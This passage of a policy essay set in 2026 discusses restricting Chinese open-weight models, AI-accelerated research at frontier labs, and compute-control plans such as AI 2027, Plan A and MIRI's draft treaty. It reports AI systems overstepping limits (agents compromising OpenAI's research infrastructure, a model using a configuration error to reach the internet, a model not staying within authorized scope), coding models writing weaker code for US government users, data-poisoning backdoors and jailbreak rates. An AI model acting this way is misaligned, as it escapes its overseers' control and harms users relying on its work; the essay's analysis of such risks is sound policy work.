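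### A ban on federal use

A restriction on government use of Chinese open-weight models would bind agencies and perhaps their contractors, and purchasing officers could enforce it through contracts. It meets few legal objections because the government may choose its own suppliers, a point nobody disputed in Anthropic's case.

A specific security concern is also a reason to restrict Chinese models. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The vulnerability score of one of them, Qwen3-Coder, rose by 130 percent, according to the Manhattan Institute.

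Restrictions on Chinese models are hard to enforce because an agency that buys an American product might be running a Chinese model without knowing it. Cursor's coding model, for example, is derived from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. To find such models, officials would have to make suppliers disclose which models their products are derived from.

A federal ban would not apply to the private market. In August, 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The House committees warned that such figures may be far too low because they miss companies that run models on their own servers. But OpenRouter's figures may also overstate the open-weight share, since big customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can bypass the service and buy from those companies directly.

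### A ban on hosting

The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes new laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory that can run models of about 120 billion parameters. K3's file is twelve times the size of that memory, so most people who want to use K3 have to rent it from a company with a data centre. American companies that host open models include Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks.

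Hosts are easy for a government to find. Officials could require them to screen their customers or to drop Chinese models altogether. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. (Z.ai has an obvious interest in this conclusion.)

But customers can also rent chips and load K3's weights onto them, without using a host that offers the model as a ready-made service. To stop this, cloud companies would have to inspect what their customers run, which would be far more intrusive than no longer offering K3 as a service. Foreign hosts and companies with their own servers would also escape the ban.

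The Entity List is an awkward tool for restricting Chinese open-weight models because it mainly restricts what Americans supply to a listed company. Listing Moonshot might disrupt the agreements that K3's licence requires some hosts to sign with the company. But 81 percent of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters are released under the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hosts can use these models without dealing with their developers.

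A hosting ban would also raise costs for American companies. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the House report. Large companies could run the Chinese models on their own machines, but small companies would often have to pay for American ones.

### A ban on download or possession

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would apply to everyone in the United States. The government could begin by ordering Hugging Face to remove Chinese models, which made up 41 percent of downloads there in the year to February 2026, but people could still share copies or download them from foreign sites. To enforce a ban on possession, investigators would have to search private computers and prove that a modified model was derived from a banned one.

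Presidents often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict foreign technology, but the act exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Free speech is another obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is unclear whether a court would extend this protection to model weights, which no person can read.

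The ban would stop law-abiding Americans from using the models but would have little effect on criminals or anyone abroad. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that American security researchers would also be unable to examine them. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after closed models' safeguards had blocked its requests for help, which the ban would have prevented it from doing.

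### A ban on publication by American developers

American developers are few and well known, so requiring a licence to publish weights would be easy to enforce, but it would need a new legal basis. Export rules have long exempted technology that its owner makes available to the public without restricting further distribution, and *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the passage of the 2025 rule that applied this exemption to weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) say in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. If weights count as speech, courts would also be especially suspicious of a requirement to get permission before publishing them.

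This ban would leave every Chinese model available. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* makes this point about biological and chemical weapons, and adds that attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Those requirements are a weaker obstacle to hacking, where a working program may be all an attacker needs. But the continued availability of Chinese models matters for hacking too, because the open model that could build working exploits, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is Chinese.

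A ban on American publication would be the easiest of these measures to enforce against companies, but it would do little to prevent misuse and would deprive American agencies of a domestic open model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalizing open models would favour companies selling closed ones and let other countries take the lead in open models.

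### Security, competition and sovereignty

The security case for restricting Chinese models rests partly on tests by CAISI. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when common jailbreaking techniques were used, compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on American ones. Publishing the weights was not the cause, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any other American model tested.

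These findings matter most to companies that deploy the models. They are less relevant to criminal misuse, because a criminal with a private copy of an American open model can remove its safeguards too.

Hidden flaws are harder to assess. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and UK AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a secret trigger in a language model. Chinese law obliges companies to help with intelligence work. There is no public evidence that Beijing has planted such a trigger, but outsiders cannot reliably rule one out. Uren finds the House report vague about this risk and thinks companies should guard against hidden flaws wherever a model was made. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all output from its models as untrusted.

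Both sides also appeal to competition. An August article in Just Security (2026) argues for restricting Chinese models because they are pushing out American open-source developers. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, drew the opposite conclusion and told Rogin and Frankel that America has to lead in open models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer told the committees that they choose models for price, performance, speed and flexibility. A restriction would leave such companies worse off unless there were an American open model that was good on these counts.

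In this debate, sovereignty means control over one's own data and systems. In January a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give news organizations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The Atlantic Council notes that OpenAI could comply because the records were on its servers, whereas a company that runs an open model itself keeps its own records. But that company usually still depends on others for chips and software. An article in Lawfare compares China's free models to the subsidized telecom equipment that left Ethiopia dependent on Chinese suppliers.

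### Paying for open models

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies.

The leading labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, or protection from competition law, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any lab using this protection should, in return, release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they have passed independent risk evaluations. American labs' open releases have so far been voluntary and irregular, and a schedule would let customers plan their use of American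 models.

The institute admits that the models would have to meet conditions that are hard to combine: they must beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten the labs' intellectual property. Recent lags suggest that the timing could be tight. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old. A lab that opened each of its models six months after launch would usually offer a weaker model than the best free Chinese one, although it might still compete on size, cost or trust. A lab that opened them after two months would have much less time to recover its training costs.

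Either plan would have the government encourage the diffusion that makes exclusive control impossible. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan already leaned this way, saying that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. This is some evidence that American officials do not simply want to keep the capability to themselves.

### Beijing's draft rules

Much of the supply of open models now depends on China. Hedlin's examples of the most capable ones come from four Chinese companies: Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a July 7 Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On July 17, President Xi Jinping called for more open source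 in a speech in Shanghai. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that Xi also demanded "security and controllability" there, and concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two demands.

On October 16 two Chinese ministries published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies, including model weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict a model trained on "important data" if it has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. Important data is a broad legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public. K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size threshold. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of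 10^26 FLOP, the same as in the American rule of 2025.

The draft has large exceptions. It would not cover technology already in the public domain, and exports of open-source AI could receive a licence automatically. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. The 2025 American rule also did not restrict remote use, but it exempted published weights entirely. Under the Chinese draft, an unpublished model is not yet in the public domain, so its developer might need a licence for the first release. Even if the ministry grants that licence automatically at first, it could later start refusing.

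Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for imposing such a duty while a draft was still open for comment. The duty applies, among other things, to licensing Chinese technology abroad, which might include publishing weights under an open licence. The ministry can add further cases.

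CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* presents the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so for now. The record so far supports her. GLM-5.3 was still downloadable a week after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on November 4, during the consultation. The ministries stopped taking comments on November 15, and the final rules will determine whether the largest models need individual approval.

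Developers could also decide on their own to stop releasing open weights. Chinese labs have given up revenue to win users and trust, and a lab that no longer needs to win them may prefer to sell its best model. But neither the labs nor Beijing had ended open releases by December 2026.

### If the releases stopped

The diffusion objection holds only if someone keeps publishing strong models. If nobody published a better model than K3.1 Pro for a year after December 3, its lag would grow from 93 days to 458, or about 15 months. That is within the one to two years that Aschenbrenner considered a useful margin. A takeover of the American labs could then keep a dangerous new ability from criminals for much longer than it could in 2026.

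If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing model weights, Moonshot and Z.ai would still have their models, and the Chinese army could still use them. Foreign governments would lose their free alternative to American services, and the Pentagon would lose some of its bargaining power over American suppliers. The diffusion objection would remain strong against a takeover meant to stay ahead of China, but it would be weaker against one meant to prevent misuse or secure access.

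The Chinese government could not end open releases alone. American developers would continue to publish open models unless the US government stopped them, and Mistral, a French company that signed the July letter, is outside the direct control of both governments. Still, the best open models come from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, and the Chinese government has now drafted rules for controlling the release of such models.

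## AI research inside the labs and whether their lead could grow

The lag between open and closed models would also grow if the leading labs sped up, even if Chinese developers kept publishing. Those labs now use their own models for AI research. A better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, and that one helps build its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. A lab can use a new model for research months before selling it, and it has the chips to run thousands of copies. A follower has weaker models and usually fewer chips.

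A defender of the takeover forecast can therefore accept that published models trail by only a few months and still think the labs are worth seizing. On this view, a government would seize a lab to get its unreleased model and the compute to run it, and it can't get either from the weights a Chinese company publishes.

Suppose a leader is four months ahead and starts to move twice as fast as its follower. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as the follower would make in twelve, while the follower makes six months' worth. The lead grows to 4 + 12 − 6 = 10 months of the follower's progress, which is close to the one to two years that Aschenbrenner wanted as a safety margin. Whether anything like this is happening depends on how fast each side is moving, and most of the evidence is about the leaders.

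### How much of the work AI does

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

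Anthropic based the measure on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged that its own models did the rating. A model might misjudge how much another model contributed, and outsiders cannot check the records.

Even if the 26 percent figure were accurate, it would not be enough to calculate the overall speed-up. If it refers to working time, and Claude did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, the work would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would also require the other 74 percent to go about one and a half times as fast, which is possible because Claude helps with most of it.

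OpenAI made a similar claim on September 6. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still set priorities and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

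In October OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. The company warned that the other results could contain errors. The manuscripts are good evidence that a lab can have a much stronger model than the public has seen, but weaker evidence about AI research, where it is harder to check whether an idea was worth pursuing.

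### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measures of activity tend to exaggerate progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but cautioned that this overstates the gain. Surveys are no more reliable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

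METR then worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where it had access to internal data and held about fifteen staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

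Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

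METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI would multiply that pace by about 1.7.

That is compatible with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. There is therefore little evidence either for or against a doubling.

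Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

In the earlier example, the doubling turned a four-month lead into a ten-month lead. With the low end of METR's range, the lead after six months would be 5.8 months, and with the high end it would be 16. All these figures assume that the follower keeps its old pace, which METR did not measure.

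### Acceleration and its limits

The labs could move faster for a while without starting a process that feeds itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the difference. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers, the training compute and other outside inputs stay the same. In their model this happens when

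(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at 6.5, because a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The middle term then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more index point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

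As a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.6, so the loop would not sustain itself. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But the effect per point may be above this average for the newest models, and the economists expect it to grow.

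Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting in informal Slack polls a twelvefold gain, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence. The internal model is also probably more than 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, so its threshold would be higher.

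A lab's lead could still grow, because the lab only has to move faster than its follower. It can do that with an ordinary speed-up while it keeps adding staff and chips. But the calculation counts against a lead that grows faster and faster until nobody can catch up.

Bottlenecks could also end the acceleration. Suppose that training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute to a tenth, training needs 55 percent of the original compute, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. The gain cannot exceed twofold until AI also improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Researchers may also run short of data or of compute for experiments. METR saw no sign that a major bottleneck would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in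 this conclusion.

### When the follower has research agents too

A follower can also use AI for research. Open models are good enough to write experiment code and monitor training runs, and a lab like Moonshot can use its own unreleased models as well. The table extends the example to a follower that speeds up while the leader moves at twice the old pace:

| Follower's pace over six months | Follower's progress | Lead in months at the old pace | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
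|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | 10 | 5 months |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 9 months | 7 | 3.5 months |
| Unchanged for four months, then doubled | 8 months | 8 | 4 months |
| Doubled from the start | 12 months | 4 | 2 months |

The third case is perhaps the most realistic, because it assumes that the follower gets an equally useful research model four months after the leader did. The lead doubles from four months to eight and then stops growing. But the follower is always where the leader was four months earlier, so an outsider measuring the lag by the calendar would see no change.

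The value of the larger lead depends on what a state wants from it. An army has a bigger advantage if its models are eight months ahead, measured at the old pace of progress, than if they are four months ahead. But the follower is also moving twice as fast, so it still needs only four months to reach the leader's current level. A state trying to keep a dangerous ability from criminals would therefore have no more time to prepare than before, and it would face new dangers more often.

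The compute needed to run AI agents makes it harder for a follower to keep up. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At the median rate, a lab with 1,000 researchers would need $600,000 worth a day. Open models cost less per token, but a Chinese lab would still have to divert chips from training or from paying customers to run its agents. Chip export controls therefore do more to preserve a lead as AI takes over more of the research.

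Trailing labs may not be able to pay to use the leader's models for AI research. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic's Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about distillation and is designed to give worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic's own researchers can use a model without these limits.

The methods behind the speed-up might still spread. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details could give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic's faster pace depends at least partly on knowledge that a competent rival could copy. A government project could guard that knowledge better than a company that publishes research and sells products, but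 R1 showed how quickly another lab can develop a method independently.

### What a pause costs

A lead shrinks whenever the leader pauses, and a pause sets the leader back further if AI had been speeding up its work. A leader moving at twice the follower's pace forgoes two months of progress at the old pace for every month it pauses. In the first example, after six months, a leader that had paused for one month would be eight months ahead instead of ten.

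OpenAI paused some model training twice in 2026. On July 20, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on October 1 after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

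If OpenAI had otherwise been progressing at twice a follower's pace and had stopped entirely for those 25 days, the two pauses would have shortened its lead by about 1.6 months. The actual loss was probably smaller because much of the research continued. When OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra, its newest model, on August 7, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2 percent in a week. But OpenAI's researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. By these figures, total use fell by about 2 percent. Researchers can still learn from experiments on older models, though presumably less about how to build the next one.

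A government project that merged the labs would face a larger interruption. Staff would have to move to secure sites, get clearances and combine software that the companies had developed separately. If this stopped progress for three months and the project then returned to twice the follower's pace, its lead after six months would be four months, the same as at the start. Without the merger, it would have been ten. If the work stopped for four months, the follower would draw level by the time it restarted. A government could reduce the lost time by keeping the teams working separately during the transition, but it would then gain less from pooling their chips and ideas.

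Having separate labs also limits the damage to the country when one of them has an accident. Anthropic kept training while OpenAI was paused, so the American lead over China did not depend on how fast OpenAI repaired its security. A single project that suffered the same incident would have to choose between stopping the whole American effort and continuing with weak safeguards. But a lab that pauses today risks losing customers and researchers to its American competitors, while a merged project would have no American competitors. That fear is one reason labs want to slow down together. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

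Withholding a finished model affects a lab's lead differently from pausing training. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI could keep what it had learned from building a model stronger than those on the market, while competitors could not test it or train on its answers. If OpenAI's researchers could use the model safely inside the company, withholding it might have lengthened OpenAI's lead.

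### Where a growing gap would show

Public benchmarks could easily miss all this because outsiders can only test the models that labs release. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure, 1.9, partly by including unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

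METR identified three recent models that Anthropic had trained but not released by November 5. The company had finished training one in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. An open model that matched every model on sale that day might still have been well behind Anthropic's best internal model. A safety decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra would widen this hidden gap while making open models look closer.

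The table suggests a second reason for caution, which is that a lag measured in months can stay the same or even fall while the difference in capability grows. Analysts should therefore also watch the gap in index points, which was 8 in early 2026. If AI research is extending the leaders' lead, that gap should widen by several points within a year and be widest on long private tasks. If followers are getting the same help from their own models, open models' scores should start to rise faster too.

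The dates when labs finish training their models would be even more useful, because analysts could then measure the lag from when a lab first had an ability rather than when it first sold it. Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that labs could safely publish, such as how much compute they use for experiments and research agents, and the share of their technical advances that comes from AI. A government can require such figures without owning a lab. Anthropic already plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. No comparable arrangement exists for the Chinese labs, so even officials who knew exactly how fast the American labs were moving would have to guess how far ahead they were.

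## Three plans for controlling more than the labs

A government that waits until it can measure the labs' lead may act too late to use it. The first system that frightens officials into acting might also be the first that can do AI research by itself. By then the necessary theory and code, along with models that are nearly good enough, could be available everywhere, and private companies could own enough chips to compete with a state project. Even if the government seized the first developer that day, others might have equivalent systems within a year.

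The alarm could also come earlier. Suppose the first AI that can do long, routine jobs is no good at research, and that one that can do research needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. The economic shock from the first system would alert officials years before anyone could build the second. They could use those years to bring most large-scale compute under state control. Methods and models would still spread, but nobody outside the government's reach would have enough chips to build the second system.

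This depends on a long gap between the two systems, and the evidence from 2026 suggests a short one. A model that can finish a long job can usually help with AI research too, and the labs' models were already doing much of the work on their successors in the year Mythos alarmed Washington. But people still supervised that work, so there may be some time left.

Three published plans describe how governments could control compute as well as labs. The scenario AI 2027 concentrates compute in one American company. AI 2040's Plan A and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put compute under joint American and Chinese supervision.

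### One company with half the compute

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario with two endings. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one as leading to human extinction and the other to an irreversible concentration of power. In the second, called the "slowdown" ending, the leading American company discovers that its best model is working against it and takes time to build a safer one.

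Meanwhile, to keep America ahead of China, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing American companies' AGI projects and make them sell most of their compute to the leader, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. This is an extreme form of soft nationalization, because the leading company remains private but works under a committee of officials and executives. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in 2026.

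The order would be easy to check because it would cover only a few companies, whose locations are known. It would not limit the size of a training run. It would mainly give the leader 2.5 times as much compute, equivalent to about ten months of progress if efficiency triples every year. That lead might allow a pause, but only once. The order would not affect papers already published or weights already downloaded, and it would not bind Chinese developers.

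### Plan A

The AI Futures Project followed its forecast, *AI 2027*, with *AI 2040* in July 2026. Plan A of *AI 2040* is a scenario that the group explicitly recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A pauses AI development for only part of the decade. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), companies train ever larger models in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at about the level of a human genius. Researchers use the pause to work on alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Afterwards, companies deploy millions of these AIs. Only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

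The two governments control chips and data centres, tracking 98.5 percent of AI chips and keeping them at audited locations called whitesites. Neither side has to trust the other, because each installs devices in the other's data centres that can enforce a pause in training, and the newest computers are kept where the rival could reach and destroy them. A country that broke the deal would risk losing the machines it hoped to use. The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology, and assumes about ten years before anyone can build large amounts of compute that others cannot track.

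Plan A would open up the AI research that Aschenbrenner's project would keep secret. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls openness the "beating heart" of the plan, because the countries agree to let each other see all AI research and then discuss what to forbid. Companies have less reason to race for a better algorithm if they must share it. Regulators also steer them towards improvements that come from larger training runs, since a rival who read about these would still need a data centre to reproduce them. Open weights that people have already downloaded would stay in circulation.

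Other countries take part through a consortium. One participant in the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that democracies other than the United States would get real decision-making power in it, because China would object to the possibility of being outvoted.

### The draft treaty

MIRI is a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Its draft treaty is based on reasoning close to the diffusion objection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty is therefore meant to bind every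 country.

An executive council governs it, at first consisting only of the United States and China, and decides by consensus. A technical body tracks chips and supervises training. The draft measures clusters by how many Nvidia H100s they equal in speed:

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
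| Training a model | More than 10^22 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | More than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned both DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the larger gpt-oss model, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The cluster limit follows from the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

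Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the work operators declare to check what the monitored chips are doing. They could also restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would let a company keep serving customers but prevent it from training large models. If inspectors could not verify how a facility used its chips, its owner would have to switch them off.

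Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot stop people from using open weights that are already public, and their plan restricts only large modifications. The cluster limit would even let people run some very strong models. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at about the same speed, so the 16-chip set-up for Kimi K3 described earlier would be just small enough to escape monitoring. Every strong open model published before such a treaty takes effect makes the treaty less useful against misuse.

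Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from its members, which would give them a reason to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters. According to the draft's own commentary, withdrawal is hard to prevent, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a bomb.

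MIRI does not think governments are ready for this. Its *Summary* (2026) suggests that the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come later.

### What each plan controls

| Control point | AI 2027's slowdown ending | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
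|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Trailing American labs stop AGI work | Labs keep working under shared rules | All labs stop frontier training |
| Chips | The leading company buys most of its American rivals' compute | Governments track 98.5 percent | Governments register clusters above the limit and track sales |
| Data centres | The leading company uses them | Audits, and devices installed by the rival power | Constant inspection, or a shutdown |
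| Research | The order does not address it | Open to everyone, with bans by agreement | Bans or monitoring for work that leads towards superintelligence |
| People | The order does not address them | Free to share their work | Interviews, checks on employment, protection for whistleblowers |
| Foreign developers | Outside the order | Bound if their government joins | Bound if their government joins, otherwise denied chips |

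None of the plans requires a state to own a lab. Plan A and the draft treaty work through international agreement and domestic regulation, and the treaty explicitly lets companies keep their chips. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues mention that the American government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation, but the treaty does not depend on it.

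The treaty would therefore control far more than Aschenbrenner's merged project would, while leaving ownership almost unchanged. It would also end most of the labs' business of building better models, which their shareholders might consider worse than a buyout.

### When the same training needs fewer chips

Better methods would weaken the treaty's limits just as they weaken chip quotas. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, the 16 unmonitored chips soon become a serious gap:

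| Years after the treaty | Time for 16 H100s to match an original 10^24 FLOP run | Cluster that would still need two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 8 months | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 27 days | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4 | 9 days | 0.2 of an H100 |

After three years, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and say it would be wrong in any case, so they propose banning research that makes training much more efficient. The head of the technical body could also lower the limits immediately for 30 days while the council decides whether to keep the change.

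The ban would not remove methods that people already know and that take little compute. DeepSeek improved an open model with 32 billion weights by training it on about 800,000 examples from R1. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so at 10,000 tokens per example, one pass through the data would need about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Even three passes would use less than half the amount that requires approval. The R1-Zero experiment used 101,000 chip-hours, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, which is over the limit for further training of an existing model. The treaty would thus be much better at stopping new large-scale reinforcement learning than at stopping people from copying skills that some available model already has.

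Plan A accepts more of this erosion. It assumes that algorithms will spread and tries to make progress depend mainly on compute. Legal projects would apply any new method to far more chips than a covert project could, so they would probably stay ahead. But if someone discovered how to build superintelligence on a few hundred chips, a larger data centre would offer little protection.

### Secret data centres

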